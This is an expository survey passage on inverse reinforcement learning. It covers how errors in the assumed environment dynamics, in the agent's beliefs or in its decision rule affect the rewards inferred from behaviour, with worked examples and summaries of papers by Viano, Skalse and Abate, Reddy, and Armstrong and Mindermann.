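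Adversarial methods have the same requirement, because the imitator has to act before the classifier can compare its steps with the agent's. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* that the imitator in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning has access to the agent's environment throughout training. The dynamics change only when researchers test the recovered reward.

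Herman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, without access to the environment or a realistic simulator, the model-free methods of the time either ignored states and actions missing from the record or tended to generalise wrongly to them. Researchers can often run a robot again to collect the missing data, but they can't take control of a wild bee to try the flowers it avoids. Simulating the bee would require a model of flight, wind and nectar, and model-free methods were meant to avoid the need for such a model.

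### How much performance can a wrong model cost?

Viano and colleagues study a learner that tries to visit each state as often as an expert does, though its own environment has different dynamics. An example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of another car with different brakes. They let the reward depend only on the state, since the value of an action changes with the dynamics. They then compare two learned policies. The first comes from an expert who acted in the learner's environment, and the second from one who acted in the other environment. If both experts behave optimally and the learner can reproduce their visits, the difference in value between the policies is at most

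γ R_max d / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities add up to a total, and d is the largest of these totals. Suppose the environments differ only in button 2, which always works in one and works half the time in the other. Then d is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

For a patient agent, even a small mismatch makes the bound uninformative. No two policies can differ in value by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is useful only when d is below 2(1 − γ)/γ. An error in a button's reliability must therefore be below about 11 percentage points when the discount factor is 0.9, and below about 1 percentage point when it is 0.99.

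Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a learned simulator has to be. Suppose the largest reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the loss should be at most 1. Then d can be at most 1/90, so the error in a button's reliability can be at most 0.56 percentage points. For a button that works half the time, reducing the standard error to that level takes 8,100 presses. Since d depends on the worst estimate, the rarest action determines how much data the observer needs. The bound gives a sufficient level of accuracy, so a less accurate simulator may also work. However, the bound applies to the loss inside the simulator, not in the real environment.

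Their example shows how the loss arises. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good place with a reward of 1 per step, and action 2 leads to a bad place with a reward of −1 per step. Neither place has an exit. The expert always chooses action 1, but in its environment that action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad place. The learner's own action 1 never fails, but it treats the expert's accidental visits to the bad place as deliberate and matches them by choosing action 2 10% of the time.

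With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner loses 1.8 because of this mistake, while the bound allows a loss of 18. Based on this example, Viano and colleagues call the bound tight. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, but not that it can grow as fast as the bound does when the discount factor rises.

Sometimes the learner can't match the expert's visits. Suppose the flawless two-place agent starts at B and leaves immediately because button 2 always works, while the observer thinks it works only half the time. No policy in the observer's model leaves B that fast. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a matching policy exists, which compares the ranks of two matrices. The test checks only whether the equations have a solution, not whether that solution consists of valid probabilities. Here they have a solution in which the agent presses button 2 at B 200% of the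 time, so the test would wrongly indicate that a matching policy exists.

To reduce the damage from a mismatch, Viano and colleagues let an imaginary opponent take control of the learner with a fixed probability and make the worst possible move. If this probability is 10% in the example above, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad place, so the learner always chooses action 1 and loses nothing. This robust method has a weaker general guarantee than the standard method because the opponent can make the learner too cautious.

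In simulated grids, the standard method got worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed close to the best achievable performance. The robust method did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. The researchers reported its results with the opponent strength that performed best among those they tried. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way, and needs a rough estimate of how much the two environments' dynamics differ.

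### Can a small error in the model reverse the reward?

The bound from Viano and colleagues shrinks to zero as the two environments become more alike. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no comparable guarantee holds for the reward itself if the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

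With a reward of this kind, r(s, a, s′), more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for another doesn't affect behaviour as long as the average reward under the transition model stays the same. The reward for a transition that never happens can be any number. Skalse and Abate call such changes S′-redistribution.

Suppose the observer believes that button 2 always works, when it fails 1% of the time. In the observer's model, the agent can never press button 2 at A and stay there, so a reward of 1,000 for this event fits the behaviour as well as a reward of −1,000. In the real environment, the reward of −1,000 subtracts an average of 10 from each press of button 2 at A. The reward of 1,000 adds an average of 10, which would make the agent press button 2 at A almost every time.

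Their theorems apply when the observer's transition model differs from the true one, by any amount, for at least one state and action, and the assumed decision rule gives the same behaviour for any two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution. Perfect optimality and the usual softmax rules meet the second condition. When both conditions hold, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, whichever transition model and discount factor one uses to compare them.

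A small error in the model doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the largest possible distance. They can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the transition model. This is a worst-case result. An observer who prefers simple rewards might have a much smaller error, because they would probably not assign a reward of 1,000 to an event that never happens in their model.

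Skalse and Abate note that the theorems may not apply if the reward can't depend on the next state, because S′-redistribution then can't change the reward. For the two-place agent with a place-only reward, an observer with any positive estimate of button 2's reliability infers the right preference, and an error in the estimate affects only the preference's inferred strength. An observer who wrongly thinks that button 2 always works infers the same wrong strength as one who uses a temperature of 1 for an agent whose temperature is 1.5.

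Skalse and Abate show that, even with a restricted class of rewards, a softmax observer is sure to rank policies correctly only if the wrong transition model has the same effect as a wrong temperature. The observer's error about the bee doesn't meet this condition, because it affects only the red flower. A different temperature could make the bee's preference between the flowers look stronger or weaker, but could never reverse it.

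### Other agents as part of the environment

The result of an action often depends on what other agents do. An observer can include those agents in the transition model as long as their behaviour stays the same, just as the emptying of the red flower summarised the visits of other insects. If their behaviour changes, the agent's environment changes too.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this problem in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. One of their examples is a ranger patrol that wants to learn what poachers are after. A softmax follower chooses action b with probability proportional to

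exp(η Σ μ(a) r(a, b)), summed over all the leader's actions a.

Here μ(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a, r is the follower's reward, and η is 1 divided by the temperature. While the leader's policy stays fixed, the follower's behaviour reveals only rewards averaged over the leader's actions.

Suppose the rangers divide their time equally between north and south. One possible poacher gets a reward of 2 in an unguarded area and 0 in a guarded one. Another has the same rewards in the south, but in the north gets 4 when it is unguarded and −2 when it is guarded. Both average 1 in either area, so both go to each area half the time, and further observation won't distinguish them. If the rangers instead spend 75% of their time in the north, and the temperature is 1, the first poacher goes south 73% of the time and the second 88%.

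For the poacher, each patrol schedule is a different environment. Two schedules are enough here to work out, for each position of the rangers, how much more he gains from one area than the other. But we can't tell from his choices whether he likes having the rangers in the north regardless of where he goes himself, just as we can't tell from the bee's choices whether it enjoys sunshine.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that observing the follower's response to only one leader policy can leave the leader unable to plan well. For any temperature, there are games in which no method limited to such observations can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with a probability above one half, even with unlimited data. The loss is what the leader forgoes by planning for the inferred reward instead of the true one, given that the follower responds to the new plan. An error in the inferred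 reward that doesn't change the leader's plan therefore causes no loss.

In their solution, the leader chooses policies that make the follower's responses informative. This requires a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. After K rounds, the leader's loss is of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that, in some games with at least 32 features, no method can guarantee an average loss below R_max√(d/K)/44 after K rounds, where R_max is now the leader's largest absolute reward and K is at least 4d. Both results imply that halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. However, the first grows with d and the second with √d, a difference of a factor of six for 36 features.

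In this model, the follower responds to each policy as if no other policy mattered. Real poachers who suspected that the rangers were studying them might deliberately visit the less valuable area for a few weeks, causing the rangers to infer the wrong reward and guard the wrong animals.

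## Can the agent's beliefs about the world be inferred along with its reward?

An agent chooses actions by what it expects them to do, which may differ from what they really do. Suppose button 2 starts to fail half the time, and the two-place agent, which cares only about place, doesn't notice. It still presses button 1 at A and button 2 at B 80% of the time. An observer who knows about the fault will infer a gap of 4.16 between the places, while the agent's actual gap is 2.77. Telling the agent about the fault shows the error, because the agent will then press button 1 at A only 72% of the time, while the observer will still expect 80%.

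An accurate environment model can lead an observer to infer the opposite of the agent's real preference. If somebody swaps the buttons and the agent doesn't notice, its usual presses take it away from A and keep it at B. An observer who knows about the swap will conclude that the agent prefers B, while one who assumes the old wiring will correctly infer that it prefers A. To infer the reward, the observer needs the agent's **internal model**, which is the transition model (and the sensor model, if its perception is limited) that the agent acts on.

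### Rational expectations

The usual way round this problem is to assume that the agent's internal model is the true one, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as strong, because an observer with enough data can estimate the real transition probabilities and then treat the agent's beliefs as known. The agent may still be surprised when a button fails, but it is assumed to know how often buttons fail.

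The assumption of rational expectations rules out agents that are superstitious, have poor intuitions about physics or are still learning how their environment works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic study in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newton's laws. An observer who makes the assumption has to explain such errors as preferences. If a tennis player misjudges the ball and hits it into the net, the observer will infer that the player wanted it to go there.

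Dropping the assumption of rational expectations adds many more unknowns. The two-place agent's reward has four unknowns. Its internal model also has four, because for each state and action it needs only the probability that the next state is A. The discount factor brings the total to nine, while the policy still supplies only two numbers. (Rawat and Rust's formula gives 11 unknowns here, and they wrongly state that the equations outnumber the unknowns.) With n states and k actions, there are n²k + 1 unknowns. The earlier grid of 100 squares with five actions therefore has 50,001 unknowns instead of 500, with the same 400 constraints.

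If the observer assumes rational expectations, the two-place agent's four beliefs are no longer unknown. If the observer also assumes a discount factor, only the four rewards remain unknown, as in the earlier sections. The observer can instead assume the rewards are known and infer the beliefs.

### Fixing the reward

Suppose an experimenter pays the two-place agent, so the observer knows that the difference in reward between A and B is 4.16. If the agent is sure that button 1 always keeps it in place, the observer can infer from its 80% frequencies that it thinks button 2 works half the time. The data can also contradict the assumed reward. If the difference were 2, even an agent that trusted both buttons completely would press button 1 at A only 73% of the time, so no beliefs about the buttons could explain 80%.

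Professional sport is a natural place to try this because the players' aim is fairly clear. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether top players serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. One player serves throughout a service game, which ends when either player has at least four points and a lead of at least two. The researchers assumed that the server wants only to win this game. They had between 1,050 and 2,372 hard-court serves for each of ten pairings of elite players.

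For each serve direction, the researchers inferred the server's estimates of the probability that the serve will land in and the probability that the server will then win the rally. Both estimates could vary with the score and the directions of recent serves. The model needed 32 parameters for these probabilities and one for random variation in the server's choices. The researchers also estimated the real probabilities from the results of the points, without assuming that the server knew them. Under rational expectations and optimal play, the two sets of estimates should agree.

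They didn't agree. The fitted amount of random variation was close to zero, and a near-perfect optimiser mixes only between options that are almost equally good. Varied serves therefore fit the model only if players thought all three directions were about equally likely to win. The real probabilities differed enough for a server to exploit. The table shows five of the pairings, and its last column assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt.

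| Server and receiver | Service games won | Chance of winning under the inferred beliefs | Chance of winning with the best serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 80% | 75% | 89% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |

Small errors about single points can produce large differences over a game. Raising the share of points a server wins from 50% to 55% raises the share of service games they win from 50% to 62%.

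The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. The beliefs in the table come from a model in which the server plans for the whole game, and they are too pessimistic to fit the results. When Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server plans only for the current point, the beliefs inferred for Nadal serving to Federer implied an 81% chance of winning the game instead of 64%. They also tried a model in which the server considers only the current serve. Across the ten pairings, planning for the point fitted best in four, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the whole game in one. In the other two, a description of the serves that assumed no planning fitted best. The planning horizon therefore remained unknown even with the reward fixed, and it plays much the same role here as the discount factor.

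Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is incorrect beliefs rather than an inability to optimise. But a player might also vary serves to stop the receiver learning a pattern that would help in later games, and a model that assumes the player only wants to win the present game would infer a false belief. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the researchers also found mixed strategies that are harder for a receiver to detect and still improve the server's chances. The 32 parameters had to fit the results of the points as well as the choice of serves, which probably pulled the inferred beliefs towards the truth. The players' real misconceptions may therefore be larger than estimated.

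### Learning the internal model first

The tennis study didn't need to infer a reward. Reddy and colleagues infer both a person's reward and their internal model of the dynamics, in two stages. They first watch the person perform tasks with known rewards and estimate the internal model. They then watch the same person perform a task with an unknown reward, and infer the reward using that estimate in place of the real dynamics.

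The observer can't estimate the agent's internal model by counting transitions, because the record contains what happened, not what the agent expected to happen. But the agent's choices depend on those expectations, because its Q function depends on its internal model. The algorithm uses a separate Q function for each task and one internal model for all tasks. It adjusts them together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty for any mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

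One task is usually too few to infer both the person's beliefs and their reward. If the only task is to reach a certain square, the algorithm may settle on an internal model in which the person expects every action to lead to the best possible next state. Adding a task with a different target makes such a model harder to maintain, because the same model must also fit actions aimed at that target.

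More tasks don't always help, however. Take the agent with the known gap of 4.16 again. If it isn't necessarily sure about button 1, at least two sets of beliefs explain its 80% frequencies:

- Button 1 always works and button 2 works half the time. The choice of button then changes the probability of being at A next by 0.5, and being at A instead of B is worth 5.55.
- Each button does the other's job one time in six. The choice then changes the probability by 0.67, and being at A instead of B is worth 4.16.

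Both products are 2.77, so the choices are the same. With a discount factor of 0.5, agents with these beliefs behave identically under every reward that depends only on the place and the button, so no number of such tasks can distinguish them. The experimenter would have to make the reward depend on the outcome too. A bonus for pressing button 1 at A and ending up at B would distinguish them, because only the second agent thinks this can happen.

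Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each action to have the real effect of some action available in that situation, as when somebody mixes up two controls. This assumption made the estimates more accurate when the person's internal model was similar to the real dynamics.

One test of reward inference used a simulated grid and simulated users whose internal models of its dynamics were wrong. A standard method failed to find the users' rewards when it used the real dynamics, but recovered them accurately when it used the learned internal model. A variant of Herman and colleagues' algorithm, which estimated the rewards and the internal model at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first and then inferring the rewards.

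They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which made nine tasks with known rewards. People played as if they underestimated gravity and often crashed. The algorithm could adjust at most seven features of the game's physics, and the internal model it found ran more slowly than the real game.

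To test this model, the researchers used it to assist the players. For each key press, the software worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that position in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

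This shows that the learned model was useful, but not that the players believed it. Somebody with slow reactions also plays as if the game were slower than it is, even if they know its true speed. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the real one is too hard to think through. The assistance would help whether or not the player was wrong about the speed, but telling them the correct speed would help only if they were wrong. The experiment also didn't infer the players' rewards, so the evidence for inferring them comes only from simulations.

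### Restricting both to a few parameters

Researchers often can't set up tasks with known rewards for an animal, because they don't know how much it values a drop of juice compared with the effort of getting it. They can instead describe the animal's reward and internal model with a few unknown numbers. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call their version inverse rational control. They assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally according to its own internal model, even if that model is wrong.

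One example is a virtual-reality task from neuroscience experiments. A target called a firefly flashes briefly, and the agent has to travel to where it was, earning a reward if it stops close enough. The agent can judge its own movement only from the noisy flow of the scene around it, so it is never sure where it is relative to the target. The unknown parameters describe the agent's reward and its beliefs about how its controls move it and how reliable its senses are.

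The method works as follows:

1. The observer defines a family of possible agents, one for each combination of parameters.
2. A neural network learns how an optimal agent would act for every combination, so that the observer doesn't need to solve the task again for each guess.
3. The observer estimates what the agent perceived from where it really was, and reconstructs its beliefs about its position.
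4. The observer adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the parameters settle.

Daptardar and colleagues recovered the parameters of simulated agents about as accurately as the limited data allowed. These agents belonged to the family of agents that the method assumes. A real animal may not belong to it, and they warn that a good fit doesn't prove that it does. They also say that inferring rewards and dynamics together is ill-posed in general and becomes solvable only with enough constraints.

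Having as many measurements as parameters isn't always enough to determine the parameters. If the two-place agent cares only about place and is sure of button 1, the policy supplies two frequencies for two unknowns, the gap and the agent's belief about button 2. But a larger gap can offset a lower belief, just as it could offset a lower real reliability. An agent with a gap of 2.77 that believes button 2 always works behaves the same as one with a gap of 4.16 that believes it works half the time.

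The two agents behave differently when their circumstances change. If the discount factor rises to 0.9, the first agent presses button 1 at A 92% of the time and the second 97%. In the firefly task, the new target on each trial may similarly help distinguish between explanations of an animal's behaviour. An animal that stops short of one distant target may overestimate its own speed or may not think the remaining distance is worth the effort. An overestimate of speed would also make it stop short of nearby targets, where effort matters less.

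### Choices between clips

In all these methods, the agent's beliefs affect its choices because it has to predict where each action will lead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a kind of data that removes part of this uncertainty. A person sees two short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and says which is better. Each clip shows the states the agent passed through and where it ended up, so the person has to guess only what would happen afterwards.

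Suppose people are choosing between two clips of a robot looking for treasure, and the robot loses a point for each step. In one clip it takes a single step to the left, and in the other it takes two steps that seem to bring it closer to the treasure. Someone who counted only the points lost in each clip would prefer the shorter one. Most people would probably choose the longer one, because they also consider the steps still to come. But someone who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure, would choose the shorter clip.

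If the grid doesn't really wrap around, an observer who assumes that this person's beliefs are correct has to conclude that they see some large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by scoring each clip as

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(final state),

where V is whatever the person expects to follow, right or wrong. The observer fits r and V separately. For the person who believes in wrapping, the left edge gets a high V and no special reward. Two people who want the same thing but disagree about the grid will have the same r and different V.

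Comparing clips that end in the same state shows why this can work. In one clip, the two-place agent is at A, presses button 1 and stays at A. In another, it is at B, presses button 2 and moves to A. V(A) appears in both scores and cancels, so only the rewards for the first step matter, whatever the person believes about the buttons. If the person has the earlier place-only rewards, with a gap of 2.77, and chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1, they will prefer the first clip 94% of the time. If they have the rewards of the agent that likes its buttons, they will choose each clip half the time. No record of behaviour in one endless environment could distinguish these two sets of rewards. The clips have to start in different states, though, because if both start in the same state and every action has a fixed result, potential shaping again changes both scores by the same amount.

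Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted r correctly ranks all possible futures under two conditions. First, some reward function must describe the person's preferences over endless futures. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, and the clip's effects must eventually fade in these imagined futures. The second condition fails if the person thinks one clip leads to lasting riches and another to lasting ruin. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the person's preference between every pair of clips. In simulations with a limited number of noisy choices, their algorithm still recovered the reward efficiently when the simulated person had false beliefs.

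If people ignore what follows a clip, the method still works, because V can be the same everywhere. Assuming that people ignore what follows when they don't is more harmful. Marklund and Van Roy point to experiments from 2017 in which Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge only what a clip shows, and the learned rewards included rewards that people expected after the clip.

The method reveals less about the person's beliefs than about their reward. A high V at the left edge may mean either that they think the grid wraps around or that they think a tunnel starts there. The method also requires somebody who can watch clips and compare them, so it can't replace Russell's first input, measurements of behaviour, when the agent is a bee.

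### What behaviour implies in a new setting

An agent's policy, goals and internal model are connected, so any two of them constrain the third. Planning derives a policy from goals and a model, inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from a policy and a model, and the tennis study inferred a model from a policy and goals. Only planning is guaranteed to have a unique answer, and only for a softmax agent, because a perfect optimiser can choose freely between equally good actions.

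An observer can measure an agent's beliefs one at a time by choosing its goals carefully. Amin and Singh measured rewards using gambles with known probabilities, and the same method can measure the agent's probabilities when the rewards are known. For example, the observer could offer the two-place agent, at A, a choice between a certain payment and a payment of 1 if button 2 takes it to B. If the agent doesn't otherwise care where it ends up, the certain payment at which it switches between the two equals the probability it assigns to button 2 taking it to B.

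In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an agent's observed behaviour predicts what it will do in settings where nobody has observed it. They cite Richens and Everitt (2024), whose work implies that a causal model of the world can formally describe any AI system able to solve tasks in multiple environments. Their analysis assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where it was trained. They call an agent grounded if its beliefs meet this second condition.

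In the paper's example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The task is to predict which treatment the system will choose in a new setting, where patients also take a second drug that gives everybody good blood pressure.

The data aren't enough to determine this. For the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, so each treatment could work for all of them or for none. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every observation and everything the system has done, but lead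 it to choose different treatments. In one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other the figures are 40% and 80%.

Sometimes the observer can still make a firm prediction. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for a grounded agent, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Suppose more than two thirds of patients had naturally good blood pressure, and the treatments' success rates in that group stayed the same. Treatment 1 would then be better in every model that fits the data, so the observer would know that the system will choose it. Below that share, more records from the original setting don't help, because they contain no patients whose blood pressure the second drug has changed.

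## What must be assumed about how the agent chooses?

Even if all three of Russell's inputs are perfect, the observer cannot tell whether the two-place agent likes A or dislikes it. If the reward depends only on place, the softmax rule with a temperature of 1 turns the 80% frequencies into a gap of 2.77 in favour of A. With a temperature of −1, the same formula describes an agent that takes worse actions more often, and the gap becomes 2.77 in favour of B. The agent might also press its buttons at these frequencies out of habit, whatever the rewards are, in which case its behaviour would reveal nothing about them.

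Russell defines the problem as finding the reward that the agent is *optimising*. That word stands for the decision rule, a fourth input that the observer has to supply. Watching the agent in more environments does not remove the need for it. Reversing the signs of the temperature τ and every reward also reverses the sign of every Q and V, so Q/τ stays the same. An agent that seeks A and one that avoids B therefore press the same buttons before and after the swap, whatever the discount factor.

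### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, and looks for a decision rule (they call it a planner) and a reward function such that applying the rule to the reward produces the policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some rule produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a rule that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.

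Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does for such an agent, some reward exists under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss. A helper who can't tell which place the two-place agent prefers could divide its time equally between them, but would still lose half as much as it would by choosing the wrong place.

The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

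1. A program that produces a pair can also produce the policy with a short addition, which applies the rule to the reward. No pair that explains the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that produces the policy can, with another short addition, produce a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a zero reward with a rule that always returns the policy. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a rule that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs in that pair gives a third.
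3. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, whatever the agent is like.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the rule and the reward hardly lengthens any program. A perfect pursuer of a reward and a perfect avoider of its opposite are about equally simple.

The argument relies on a programming language in which these additions are short. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

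Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair for a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is qualitative. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct rule would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree, across cultures and even with their earlier selves, about which choices are rational. The conjecture is probably false for the two-place agent, because "wants to be at A and plans well" is about as short as the alternatives. The fourth step holds either way, so we still can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent likes A.

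### What can break the tie?

People routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Such an assumption can be modest. For example, assuming that a softmax agent's temperature is positive rules out the reversed preference, but does not determine how strong the preference is.

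Information about how the agent reaches its decisions could also help to infer its reward. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand decides to stay in against an opponent who has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. These two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether she relied on the cards or on his confidence could tell which reward she had, but only if they knew which part of her thinking represented the cards and which represented his confidence.

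Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, look for an approach between assuming nothing and assuming perfect optimality. The observer fixes some parts of the decision rule as norms and learns the others from behaviour. An observer of a doctor might fix what the doctor is trying to achieve, and learn how flexible the doctor's decisions are and how biased their beliefs are. What the observer learns depends on which parts they chose to fix.

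The observer can also learn the rule from tasks with known rewards. If an experimenter gives the two-place agent 2.77 more reward per step at A than at B, and the agent presses the button that leads to A 80% of the time, its temperature must be 1. The observer can then use this temperature in a task with unknown rewards, if the agent chooses the same way there.

### Learning the rule from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn an agent's decision rule. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Six kinds made no random errors: an optimal agent, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one that was underconfident, and two that gave too much weight to immediate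 rewards. One of these two failed to foresee temptation, and the other took a detour to avoid it. The other six kinds were noisy versions of these.

One method trained a network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to predict the agent's policy from the grid and its rewards. It then kept the network fixed and, for 1,000 grids with unknown rewards, adjusted the rewards until the network's output matched the agent's behaviour. The other method had no known rewards. It started with a network trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

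The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a planner obtained using the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six agents.

| How the observer obtained the rule | Agents without noise | Noisy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned it together with the rewards | 87% | 86% |
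| Assumed optimality, with an exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the rule did at least as well as the better of the two assumptions in both groups, but the networks planned imprecisely. For the optimal agent, the exact planner reached 98%, compared with 87% for the rule learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this only for agents without noise. Across all 12 kinds of agent, the rule learned from known rewards averaged 89% and the exact planner 72%.

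When the second method began with an untrained network instead of one that imitated optimal agents, it obtained 3% of the maximum reward. But in grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that began with the imitating network. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a planner-reward pair can predict behaviour well even when its reward is wrong.

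The simulated agents used the same rule in every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption to make about people, who probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who plans well at chess may still underestimate how long it takes to write a paper.

### Smaller errors in the rule

An observer who rightly assumes softmax choice can still use the wrong temperature or discount factor. For the two-place agent with a place-only reward, the inferred gap is

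R(A) − R(B) = τ log 4 / γ.

Doubling the assumed temperature doubles the gap from 2.77 to 5.55. Raising the assumed discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the gap from 2.77 to 1.54, because the observer assumes the agent gives more weight to where it will be one step later. In both cases the observer still knows that the agent prefers A and correctly predicts what it will do after the buttons are swapped.

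The errors matter once a reward of known size enters the comparison. Suppose the agent receives an extra 2 units of its own reward for every step at B. It will now press button 1 at A 60% of the time. The observer with the wrong temperature expects 71%. The observer with the wrong discount factor expects 40%, and so wrongly predicts that the added reward will outweigh the agent's preference for A.

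When an agent chooses between rewards at different times, assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the preference an observer infers. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 might choose between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 3 two steps later. The later prize is worth only 0.75 to it now, so it takes the immediate one 56% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the immediate prize but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later one is worth 0.93. If both prizes were available immediately, this observer would expect the agent to choose the prize worth 3 only 48% of the time, when it would actually do so 88% of the time.

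### When is a wrong rule good enough?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test of whether an observer can assume the agent chooses by one rule, f, when it actually chooses by another, g. An agent with reward R shows the policy g(R), and the observer infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed rule passes if every such R′ is close enough to R and f can explain every policy that g can produce.

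Two rewards can be called "close enough" if they have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

Their main tool is a lemma. Provided that f gives a close enough reward when it is the right rule, f tolerates a different rule g if and only if

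g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some change to the reward that keeps it close enough. To find the errors that a rule tolerates, one therefore applies the rule to every acceptable distortion of the reward.

If an observer assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal and chooses equally often among its best actions, a distortion of the reward that preserves the optimal policies doesn't change the behaviour the observer predicts. The observer therefore can't tolerate the agent using any other rule. For a softmax observer, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, while shaping and S′-redistribution don't affect the agent's choices. Under the stricter standard, a softmax observer can therefore tolerate only a wrong temperature.

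The weaker standard allows more error when the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a version of softmax in which the agent evaluates each action as if it would behave perfectly afterwards. The lemma implies that the observer can meet this standard even if the agent follows a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some probability and makes the best actions, and only those, the most frequent. For example, if an agent pressed the wrong button one time in five however much was at stake, the observer would still find the right plan, which is to go to A and stay there, but couldn't trust the inferred strength of the preference.

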